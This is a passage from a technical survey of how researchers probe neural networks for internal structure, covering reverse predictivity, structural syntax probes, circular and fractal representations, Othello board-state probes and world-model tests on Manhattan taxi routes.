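| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |

On dSprites, pretraining more than doubled the probe's score and cut reverse R² to about a seventh of its value. With random weights, the activations varied in only about two dimensions on dSprites and four on 3D Shapes, as measured by the participation ratio. The images in these datasets are so simple that the listed variables account for much of the difference between them. Reverse R² for the raw pixels of 3D Shapes is 0.84, so a network that changes its input very little gets a high reverse R² without learning anything.

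Dividing each score by its ceiling corrects for some of this. On MPI3D the ceiling is 0.96 for the random network but 0.35 for the pretrained one, so the pretrained network scores higher after the correction. On dSprites the two ceilings are almost equal, so the correction makes little difference.

### Curves, and the choice of variables

A representation can depend entirely on one variable and still have a low reverse R². For example, in the theory of word co-occurrence, the vectors for the timeline from 1900 to 2020 depend only on the year. With the decay distance s set to 1, the year's reverse R² is still only about 0.43, because the vectors lie along a curve that a linear function of the year cannot follow. The ceiling here is about 0.45, so the year explains nearly all of the variance that any single variable could explain linearly.

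The correction works less well for a circle. If the activation for a date consists only of the sine and cosine of its position in the year, the day number (1 to 365) has a reverse R² of about 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.5. Using the sine and cosine as the variables instead raises reverse R² to 1, even though the network is the same.

The choice of variables and how they are encoded can change which model scores higher. On 3D Shapes, Kutluozen and colleagues first entered cyclic variables as a sine and a cosine and left out categories such as shape. The pretrained DINOv3 scored 0.56 lower in reverse R² than the random one. When they entered every variable as a single number between 0 and 1, the pretrained model scored 0.08 higher. The order also changed for one of the other five combinations of encoder and image set. They conclude that a comparison is meaningful only when the list of variables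 is fully specified.

The same problem would arise with cities. Country labels accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations that Barenholtz studied. But latitude and longitude are only two variables, whereas there are many countries, so the labels have a much higher ceiling on reverse R². A higher reverse R² for the labels would not show that the network stores a list of countries rather than a map.

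### Predicting a model from a brain

Reverse predictivity comes from neuroscience, where researchers had long judged image models by how well their activations predict the responses of neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) instead used neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, to predict the units of artificial networks. Models that explained about half of the variance in neural responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Predictions from one monkey's neurons to another's worked about equally well in both directions, so the method does not always produce an asymmetry.

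According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the experiment used 1,320 natural or naturalistic images of ten kinds of object, and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings. Muzellec and Kar's *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025) reports that the units that neurons predicted best were better predictors of how well humans and macaques told objects apart than the units that neurons predicted worst. In this experiment, the units that shared more with the brain were also more relevant to behaviour, though the behaviour was that of humans and macaques rather than the model's own.

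In neuroscience, a low score suggests that the model computes something absent from the recorded neurons, whereas for a probe it may mean only that the researcher listed few variables.

The score also depends on how the network spreads its variance. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained an image model with a penalty that made the variance fall off faster across successive principal components. They used no neural data in training, then compared the model with recordings from 168 sites in macaque cortex. Reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%, and the activations occupied fewer effective dimensions.

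Forward predictivity, or how well the model predicts the brain, fell by what Kostousov and colleagues call a modest amount. They also report that the harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores rose from about 20% to 31%. Together with the reverse scores, this implies that forward predictivity fell from roughly 60% to about 33%. The model may have become easier to predict from the brain because it had fewer dimensions left to predict, since a linear regression from 168 sites can cover at most 168 dimensions of a layer.

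### Is variance a measure of importance?

All of this assumes that a variable matters more when it accounts for more variance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that this assumption often fails. They discuss a small network that had to report two yes-or-no features of its input. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned to report both without error on new inputs.

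In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The network read out each feature with a linear classifier, so both had the same role in the rest of the computation. The hard feature is nearly negligible by reverse predictivity, yet one of the network's two outputs depends on it entirely.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn easy features sooner, and features learned sooner get more variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Nonlinear features can also take several forms that no linear map converts into each other. XOR, for example, can be built from different intermediate boundaries, and a network that mixes these spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order,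 position, and more* (2024), found similar imbalances when a feature was more common in the training data or came at a different position in the output.

These imbalances can mislead comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks.

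Homomorphic encryption is a more extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and get the right answer in encrypted form, without decrypting anything. Every step uses the hidden variables, but neither a linear probe nor reverse predictivity would find them. The example proves only that such a system is possible. Computing this way is generally too slow for practical use, which may be one reason trained networks tend to use more readable formats.

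Like distances, reverse R² changes under rescalings that the next layer can undo. In the example with 20 coordinates, multiplying the latitude coordinate by 4.4 raises reverse R² from 0.05 to about 0.5.

Variance still matters, because a variable with a large variance is harder for noise to drown out, and changing the network's behaviour through it takes a larger push. Lampinen and colleagues also note that the imbalances can bias what a network learns later. Counting every direction equally would not help either. Their small network has two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer have no effect on what it does, yet each would get as much weight as the two that matter.

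Kutluozen and colleagues instead defend their criterion with a prediction. They expect that if a network fails their diagnostics, shifting activations along a probe's direction will work under familiar conditions but degrade under new ones. This would give the variance measures a practical use, but the prediction still needs testing. They also accept that we should not expect pretrained networks to be linear world models, since it is reasonable for a general-purpose encoder to represent more than any one list of variables.

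For example, a low reverse R² for latitude would be unsurprising, because a language model has to encode a city's name, country, language, size and fame as well as its position. A low value would refute the claim that the model arranges cities mainly by latitude, but not the claim that it has a single latitude axis or the claim that it uses one.

Intervening on a direction can show whether it matters, regardless of its variance. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose these directions with tools such as regression and principal components, which favour high-variance features. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of others. Lampinen and colleagues recommend first describing the system's behaviour in full, then looking for the parts that the known features don't explain.

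## Can probes recover distances, circles and trees?

The probes described so far predict a value for one input at a time. Other probes predict a relation between two inputs, or a whole shape, which tests claims about how activations are arranged more directly. But the researcher chooses the shape, and a linear map with enough freedom can produce a shape that the activations lack.

### Trees as squared distances

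A dependency parse links the words of a sentence into a tree by attaching each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it comes right before "was". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether ELMo and BERT arrange words by these distances. Their structural probe learns a matrix B for which

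‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

for every pair of words in a sentence. The same B has to work for all sentences, including those outside the training set.

The probe uses squared distances, which can represent any tree exactly. Suppose each link has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and each word's position is the sum of the vectors for the links between it and the top of the tree. Two words then differ only by the vectors for the links on the path between them, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between the words is the number of links on that path. Unsquared distances cannot represent a tree in which a word has three dependents. Each pair of dependents would have to be 2 apart, with the word they depend on halfway between them, which is impossible for all three pairs at once.

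The next table gives two scores. The first is the share of links that are correct when the words are joined into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance. The second is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words.

| Representation | Correct links | Correlation, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Each word simply linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
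| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

With the untrained layer, the probe mostly produced chains of neighbouring words with small deviations, so it did not learn to parse from just any mixture of the words. Hewitt and Manning also found that 64 to 128 rows were enough for B, although the activations have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. In a separate test, they used the squared length of Bh to represent a word's depth in the tree. This identified the top word in 90.1% of sentences for BERT-large, compared with 64.4% for the untrained layer.

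A probe can find most of the links without fitting the long distances well. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a simple parser that had the same parameters. The parser recovered more links from BERT in seven of nine languages, but the structural probe had a higher correlation over all pairs. A probe's score also depends on how the target trees are drawn. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), the probe scored 3 to 4 points higher on one standard scheme than on another.

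### Nonsense words

A structural probe may rely on word meaning. For example, "chef" and "cook" are often grammatically linked in text, so a probe could connect them without using the sentence's grammar. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by replacing many of the words in English test sentences with invented words of the same grammatical form. The correct trees stayed the same, and the probes had been trained only on ordinary sentences.

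The structural probe's scores dropped for all three models tested. The baseline guessed the most common tree for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline, measured by the correlation over all pairs, fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and the lead of RoBERTa, a related model, fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next. A second probe, trained to get the links right, lost an average of 15.4 percentage points, but with it BERT still led static word embeddings by 20.4 points.

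Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use meaning but draw no conclusion about the models. In ordinary sentences, meaning and grammar both help to predict the links, so training did not restrict B to grammar. A truth probe trained on a single topic has the same problem. A fairer test would also train the probe on nonsense sentences, but Maudslay and Cotterell had too few invented words to do this. They add that the target is a very reduced form of syntax. Five words have only 125 possible trees if the links have no direction or label, compared with over a billion if they have both.

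Two other studies answer parts of this criticism. *Perturbed Masking* (2020), which predates it, extracts trees from BERT without training a probe, by measuring how much hiding one word changes the model's representation of another. The share of correct links was 12.2 percentage points higher in these trees than in a chain linking neighbouring words. The method has no B that could have created this structure, but it used ordinary sentences, so meaning may still have helped. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how well models handle hierarchical grammars and grammars based only on word position. With nonsense words, the gap between the two shrank but remained in every model. This is good evidence that language models process hierarchy without relying on meaning, though it does not show that they store hierarchy as distances.

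Other researchers changed the probe. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a version that replaces the linear map with a kernel so it can find trees in a curved arrangement. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) keeps the structural probe's distances and uses the direction between two words to represent the type of relation, such as subject or object. The directions restore some of the detail that Maudslay and Cotterell found missing. However, this probe still learns from known trees, and the study covered only English.

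### Distances between places

How well a probe recovers distances on a map can depend heavily on the probe's form. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed 1,024 imaginary places on a square map 100 kilometres wide. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another, but never coordinates. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%.

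Xia and colleagues then trained probes on the last hidden state of each place's name and tested them on places left out of the training data. To predict distances, they joined the vectors for two places end to end.

| Target | Linear probe, R² | Nonlinear probe, R² |
|---|---|---|
| East–west coordinate | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| North–south coordinate | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Distance between two places | 0.20 | 1.00 |

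The linear probe can locate both places but cannot tell how far apart they are, because distance is not a linear function of the coordinates. On two joined activations, a linear probe predicts

u·hᵢ + v·hⱼ + b

which is one number for the first place plus another for the second. Suppose each place is at position 0 or 1 on a line. The distance is 0 if the positions match and 1 if they differ, which is the XOR problem again. In general, the squared distance between positions pᵢ and pⱼ is

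‖pᵢ‖² + ‖pⱼ‖² − 2 pᵢ·pⱼ

and no sum of separate contributions can produce the product in the last term.

The linear probe's R² is still above zero because central places are closer on average to everything else than places near the edge. The best possible sum bases each place's contribution on its average distance to all the others. If places are spread evenly over a square, this explains about 23% of the variance in distance. An R² of 0.20 is therefore close to the maximum for any probe of this form, and it is almost no evidence against the model's map. Xia and colleagues suggest that joining the vectors may have contributed to the poor result.

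The structural probe avoids this problem because it squares the difference after applying B. If a matrix W recovers the coordinates, setting B = W recovers the distances without further training. So a successful distance probe of this kind gives largely the same evidence as a successful coordinate probe. It also has the same weakness, since B can create distances that the activations lack.

A comparison without a trained probe is more informative about geometry. Xia and colleagues took three places at a time and compared the distances and angles among their hidden states with those on the map. The correlations were consistently high, so the map was visible in the activations themselves. It is less clear that the model built a global map from local information, because the training text also described places far apart and so stated many long distances. The networks that learned a graph from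 single links were given much less information about its global structure.

How well probes recovered the map also depended on how the model was trained. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on the answers to questions about pairs, its average distance error was even lower, at 0.003%, but nonlinear probes recovered the two coordinates with an R² of only 0.46 and 0.53. They explain that the model is never trained to predict a place's name in this setup, so the training does not directly shape the names' representations. The model may compute what it needs later, once it has read the question. Poor recovery of the map from a name's representation is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot relate the places.

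### Do spatial directions add up?

If a model arranges spatial relations like directions in space, the vector for "above and left" should be close to the sum of the vectors for "above" and "left". Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, using a Llama-3.2 model and short descriptions of objects. For four diagonal relations at layer 24, the average cosine between the sum and the actual vector was 0.40. It rose to 0.99 after they reduced the activations to a few principal components.

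Tehenan and colleagues see this as evidence for a small spatial subspace inside a larger representation. This is possible, because a model must encode much more about a sentence than position. But reducing the dimensions can also make a layout look neater than it is. For example, they found that "in front" and "behind" became almost exact opposites after the reduction, although their alignment as opposites was only 0.11 in the full space. Principal component analysis usually begins by subtracting the mean, which, when there are only two vectors, makes them exactly opposite even if they started out perpendicular. The effect is weaker with more than two relations, but a control with random vectors would show how much of the order comes from the procedure.

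### Circles

Days and months have a natural circular order, so a single direction cannot represent them well. In their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues list circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In the best-known study, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues grouped features from sparse autoencoders, which learn directions without labels, and found that some groups formed circles. When they intervened on the circles while models answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, the answers changed accordingly.

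The search did not use the order of the days. This matters because a circular probe is given an order through its targets, which are seven evenly spaced points on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). If the network has a separate, perpendicular direction for each day, a linear map can place the days on the circle in any order, even a scrambled one. Testing the probe on new sentences about the same days would not reveal that the order came from the targets.

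Leaving a whole day out of training would test whether the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle or each day just has its own direction. Suppose the probe trains on every day except Thursday, with a small ridge penalty. If each day has its own direction, the probe predicts the average of the other six targets for Thursday. The seven targets add up to zero, so that average lies on the opposite side of the circle from Thursday's true position, at one sixth of the radius. The predicted angle is wrong by half a week, the largest possible error. If the activations lie on an evenly spaced circle, the same probe places Thursday correctly. The word co-occurrence theory predicts such a circle, but a probe fitted to all seven days cannot confirm it.

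### Number lines and digits

Different probes can suggest different structures for numbers in the same model. A magnitude probe predicts a number's value, which suggests that the network represents numbers along a line. But for the numbers from 0 to 999, the hundreds digit alone accounts for 99% of the variance in value. A magnitude probe could therefore get an R² of 0.99 from ten separate features for the hundreds digit, just as a latitude probe could get a high R² from country labels.

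Levy and Geva, in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), argue that language models represent each digit of a number separately. They noticed that models' arithmetic errors tend to affect individual digits. A model might answer 452 instead of 352, whereas a slightly inaccurate number line would more often give 349 or 355. They conclude from probes and interventions that each digit has its own circular representation.

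If the network represented numbers only with these circles, a linear magnitude probe would do fairly badly. The best linear readout of a digit from its position on a circle has an R² of 0.63, because 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle but far apart in value. The R² for the whole number would be the same. A nonlinear probe that computed the angle on each circle would recover the number exactly. So a network can contain complete information about a number even when a linear magnitude probe gets a mediocre score.

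A probe's success on new numbers shows that the model reuses the same directions for digits across numbers. But the circular order could still come from the probe, because even if 352 is missing from its training set, other numbers in the set have a 3, a 5 or a 2 in the same places. One could check by training the probe without any number that has a 7 in the tens place, then testing it on those numbers. Interventions are better evidence for the circle if moving a digit's representation around it makes the model treat the digit as each of the next digits in order.

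A representation can also combine a magnitude axis with circles. Lee and colleagues' survey lists spiral representations of the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. On a spiral that climbs as it turns, height increases with the number while the position around the axis repeats, so one probe can recover the magnitude and another a repeating digit from the same activations.

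A linear probe can classify digits perfectly without showing how the digits relate. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a small transformer trained to multiply numbers. Its activations form one cluster per digit, and a direction toward each cluster is enough to read the digit. The ten clusters also form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, but this pattern and the ordering of each pentagon by remainder after division by 5 cannot be seen from ten separate readouts.

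### A fractal predicted in advance

The shapes above come from general knowledge about calendars and numbers, whereas belief-state geometry starts from a calculation of what an ideal predictor should know. Suppose a machine has hidden states, and each state makes some symbols more likely than others. An observer who sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the belief state, and it contains all the information from past symbols that helps predict future ones.

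Take a machine with two states, X and Y. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state X and 0.2 in state Y, and stays in the same state for the next step with probability 0.9. An observer starts with a 50% belief in X. After seeing a 1, the observer's belief that the machine was in X is 0.8, so the belief that it will be in X at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. After two symbols, the four possible beliefs are:

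| Symbols seen | Belief in X at the next step |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.835 |
| 0, 1 | 0.567 |
| 1, 0 | 0.433 |
| 0, 0 | 0.165 |

With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and each new symbol moves it to another point. For some machines, the set of reachable points is a fractal, with the same pattern of gaps repeating at smaller and smaller scales.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict symbols from such machines. A linear map from the activations to the triangle recovered the fractal. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to one coordinate, because the theory fixed the correct point for every sequence before anyone looked at the network, and the map had to get thousands of points right with few weights. With three symbols, for instance, there are 59,049 sequences of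 length ten. If each sequence had a random target, a linear map from 64 dimensions could explain only about 0.1% of the variance.

A fractal in a probe's output can still come from local features. In a simpler example, each symbol in a sequence is assigned a corner of a triangle and moves a point halfway toward that corner. The points form a Sierpinski triangle. Each point's position is a weighted sum of the corners, with weights of ½ for the latest symbol, ¼ for the one before, and so on, so a linear probe could recover the fractal from a plain list of recent symbols.

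Belief updates are not linear, but a sum of symbol features can approximate them closely. In the two-state machine, starting at 0.5 and adding or subtracting 0.201 for the latest symbol and 0.134 for the previous one gives all four beliefs in the table. For sequences of three symbols, the best such sum explains 97% of the variance in belief if all eight sequences count equally. A high R² is therefore weak evidence for a belief state. The real test is whether the probe recovers the fine details of the fractal, which the sum gets wrong. A linear probe on the raw symbols is a necessary baseline.

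Two of Shai and colleagues' results help to rule out simpler explanations. The first is that the fractal took shape over the course of training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. The second comes from a machine in which different belief states can give the same probabilities for the next symbol. In simpler machines, those probabilities may determine the belief state, so a network could encode the belief state just by encoding the probabilities, as any good predictor must. In this machine, distances among the activations matched distances among belief states much better than distances among next-symbol predictions. The researchers had to combine activations from several layers to see this, so the belief state was spread across layers.

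### Beliefs as functions

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions evidence that belief states also appear during in-context learning, when the weights stay fixed. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg report that Shai and colleagues found in 2026 that transformers can represent the underlying variables of a process as separate factors, which takes fewer numbers. For example, two independent machines with three states each have nine joint states, so a joint belief has eight free numbers, while two separate beliefs have four in total. If the network stores only the separate beliefs, a linear probe for the joint belief could fail, because each joint probability is the product of two separate ones. The right target for a probe may therefore depend on whether the network factors the problem.

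In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues generalize the probe's target from a number to a function. For example, a belief about the month assigns a value to every month. Their method, linear field probing, learns a vector φ(z) for every point z in the function's domain and reads the function's value there as φ(z)·h, where h is the network's activation vector. Together, the vectors φ(z) form a copy of the domain, such as a circle or a grid, in activation space. Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of this copy fully determines which functions the network can represent linearly.

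The shape of a representation limits what the network can express with it. If the representation is a plain circle, φ(z) = (cos z, sin z), an activation can represent only waves with one peak and one trough. It can encode a belief that the month is probably January, but if the evidence points equally to January and July, the two vectors cancel and the result is the same as having no information. To represent two peaks, the copy of the space needs more dimensions, such as a second circle that goes round twice a year.

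### Factoring the squares and colours of Othello

Linear probes on the Othello model need 192 directions, one for each of three states (mine, yours or empty) on each of 64 squares. A list of 192 directions does not show whether "mine on D4" and "mine on E5" have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg looked for shared parts using tensor product representations, a method from the 1990s for combining a role with whatever fills it. The squares are the roles and the three states are the fillers.

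The probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each colour, and a linear map from the activation h to a matrix B, which differs for every position in a game. The score for colour c on square s is

rₛᵀ B f_c

In the ideal case, B is the sum over all squares of rₛf_cᵀ, where c is the colour on that square. If the square vectors are nearly perpendicular, multiplying B by one of them picks out the colour on that square. Since B is linear in h, the score is also linear in h, so each combination of square and colour has an ordinary probe direction. These directions closely matched those that separately trained linear probes had found.

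This match is automatic when the square vectors have 64 dimensions, because each square can have its own coordinate and the new probe just rewrites the old probes. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore reduced the square vectors to 52 dimensions and the colour vectors to 2. The probe still reached 99% accuracy with 42% fewer parameters than the linear probes. A standard compression of the linear probes to the same size reached only 85%.

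However, high accuracy is not enough to show that the model shares parts across squares. One control replaced the model's activations with a sum of random vectors, one for each combination of square and colour. These vectors have no shared parts, yet a tensor product probe also reached 99% accuracy on their sums. Another control trained the probe on boards with randomly coloured squares.

The geometry of the square vectors did differ between the model and the controls. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch that square on the board, a much higher share than in either control. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for the random codes and 3% for the random boards. The result for the random codes shows that some of the board layout in the vectors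 comes from which positions occur in games. The increase from 24% to 54% is evidence that the model's own directions reflect the board.

The researchers also edited the activations to change the contents of squares, and the model's predicted moves changed to match with almost no errors. Edits using simple linear directions worked about as well, so this result does not favour the factored version. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg say they are not claiming that the model itself uses tensor products or separate parts for squares and colours. A stricter test would be to learn a square's vector only from whether the square is empty, then check whether the same vector predicts whose disc is on it.

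## Does a model with decodable state behave as if it had the whole structure?

An Othello position, together with whose turn it is, determines which moves are legal for the rest of the game. A network that represents the complete position should therefore predict legal moves correctly in any continuation. Researchers have decoded the Othello model's internal board state, edited it and tested the model's play, so we can compare decoding and behaviour directly.

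### Sixty-four separate readouts

As Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found, linear probes read the Othello model's board well as "mine" and "yours" but poorly as black and white.

The difference is another case of XOR. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when the product mt is +1 and white when it is −1, and no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. A network can therefore make both m and t linearly decodable while the disc's colour is hard for a linear probe to read.

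Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, studied a new copy of OthelloGPT trained on 5 million random games. The model gave legal moves in 99.8% of positions. Linear probes on the last four of its eight layers predicted the state of each square with more than 97% accuracy, and other linear probes predicted whose turn it was with more than 99% accuracy.

The board probes are 64 separate readouts, one per square, and nothing in them indicates that C4 is next to D4. Accuracy per square also overstates knowledge of the whole board. If errors on different squares were independent, probes with 97% accuracy per square would get the whole board right in only 14% of positions, and probes with 99% accuracy would in 53%. Real errors probably cluster, which would raise these percentages.

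The model may also compute the state of each square separately. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that jylin04 and colleagues found "bags of heuristics" in an Othello model in 2024, rather than a coherent world model. One such heuristic might be that a player's disc on D4 flips if the opponent has just played D3 and already holds D5. With enough such rules, a network could track the whole board without a general procedure for flipping discs.

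### Editing the board

To find out whether the model uses the board state encoded in its activations, researchers changed that state and looked at the model's predicted next move. According to Baldwin, the original study adjusted the activations by gradient descent until a nonlinear probe decoded the desired board, and had to repeat this after each later layer. With linear probes, adding one vector at one layer is enough. When Baldwin flipped two discs with this method, the moves that had become illegal disappeared from the model's predictions, and the newly legal moves became as likely as the other legal ones. In another test, the model treated a square where no one had played as occupied, which never happens in its training data.

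Some edits affected the wrong squares. Flipping the disc on A1 also flipped B2 in the model's internal board, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlapped. The model then gave a low probability to a move that should have stayed legal. Baldwin could not tell whether the overlap came from the model or from a probe that had learned to use one square as a clue to another.

Baldwin then replaced the whole board at once. The probe turns 512 activations into 192 scores, three for each square, and its pseudo-inverse turns 192 desired scores back into an activation vector. Baldwin built these vectors from positions in other games and overwrote the model's activation with them about 28,000 times. The model still largely separated the moves that were legal on the new board from those that were not. This is good evidence that the model's moves depend on the board the probes read, since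 the new vector contained little else. The edits worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6, so the layer where a property is easiest to decode is not always the best place to change it.

In another edit, Baldwin changed an early layer's representation of whose turn it was. This should affect every square, because each "mine" becomes "yours" when the other player is about to move. Later layers rebuilt the board from the other player's point of view. The new board was almost an exact reversal, but in one example the model gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones.

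Edits based on an accurate probe did not always work. Baldwin trained another model on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. A probe on this model identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but a probe on the original model, which had never trained on such players, reached 93%. Much of the information is therefore in the board itself, since discs gather near the favoured corner. Steering along the probe's direction could change the model's top move but never fully reversed its preference, and stronger steering made its predictions incoherent.

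### Testing states through their consequences

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed tests that need no access to activations. They assume that the world is a deterministic finite automaton, meaning it has finitely many states and each move from a given state leads to exactly one next state.

For example, a robot starts in cell 1 of a four-cell corridor and can move left (L) or right (R) but not through the end walls.

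| Moves so far | Cell | Legal next moves | Is RR legal next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | L, R | Yes |
| RRL | 2 | L, R | Yes |
| RR | 3 | L, R | No |

A model that allowed both moves in all three cases would get every next move right without distinguishing cell 2 from cell 3. The difference between those cells appears only two moves ahead. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two states of a minimal automaton, at least one continuation is accepted from one state but not the other, though that continuation may be long. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

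The compression test takes two sequences that end in the same state, such as R and RRL, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The distinction test takes two sequences that end in different states, such as R and RR. A continuation distinguishes them if it is valid after one but not the other. Recall is the share of distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the sequence where they are valid and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of continuations the model treats as distinguishing that actually are.

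### Driving through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each training example consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and a third on random walks. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's representations to predict the current intersection.

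| Training data | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model also found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and its location probe was right 91% of the time. But the model passed the compression test for only a tenth of the states. The probe has a separate output for each intersection, like the Othello probe's separate outputs for squares, so it could succeed even if the network had no information about which intersections are connected.

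The test itself may account for some of the low scores. Shortest routes contain no unnecessary turns, so a model trained on them gives many legal turns a probability near zero. This lowers distinction recall even if the model represents the streets correctly. For the model trained with traffic, earlier turns also reveal which streets are slow on that trip, so two routes to the same intersection can justify different predictions. Neither reason explains the shortest-route model's compression score, since the shortest route onward depends only on the current intersection and the destination.

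The compression test is also strict, because Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of sequences and counted a single mismatch as a failure. A 2.3% chance of a mismatch on every continuation would make a model fail half the time, as the random-walk model did. But the number of samples made little difference, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in certain states. The random-walk model also passed every time when tested only one turn ahead, so its errors appear only on longer continuations.

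### A reconstructed map and some detours

To show what the errors imply, Vafa and colleagues drew a street map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk model. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added real streets wherever a route was legal. When a route took an impossible turn, the algorithm added a nonexistent street, chosen to make as many of the following turns legal as possible. The map had some streets labelled northwest that led east, and others that would have to pass over several blocks.

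These streets come from the reconstruction, since the model only produces directions and need not have any fixed map. As a control, the researchers took correct routes, introduced random errors as often as the model made them, and drew a map from the results. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors are not just occasional random mistakes by a system with the right map.

Detours give more direct evidence. At each turn, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal one with a fixed probability. At a probability of 1%, the share of valid trips from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. If the test trips were similar in length to the model's training routes, which averaged about 40 tokens, a 1% chance would disrupt only about a third of them, so one detour was usually enough to make a trip fail. If the model had used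 accurate information about its current intersection, it could have treated the rest of the route as a new trip, which it handles very well. After an unusual sequence of turns, the model apparently either lacked that information or did not use it.

The random-walk model was much more robust, with 97% of its trips still valid when random turns replaced half of its own. But it failed the compression test for half the states and produced an implausible map. It seems to represent the streets incompletely rather than not at all.

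Better probe scores do not always bring much better behaviour, and two very similar activations can still lead to different continuations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the shortest-route experiment with models trained to predict several turns at once. The best version was also trained to match its own later activations. It raised the location probe's accuracy from 92.6% to 96.7%, and the average cosine between activations for two routes to the same state from 0.69 to 0.85. But compression rose only from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of trips that succeeded despite occasional detours rose only from 69% to 73%.

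### A model that passes

The original Othello model trained on random games passed the tests that Vafa and colleagues ran in 2024 almost perfectly, so a model can pass them. It scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. When the researchers replaced up to half of its moves with other legal ones, it still completed at least 96% of games without an illegal move.

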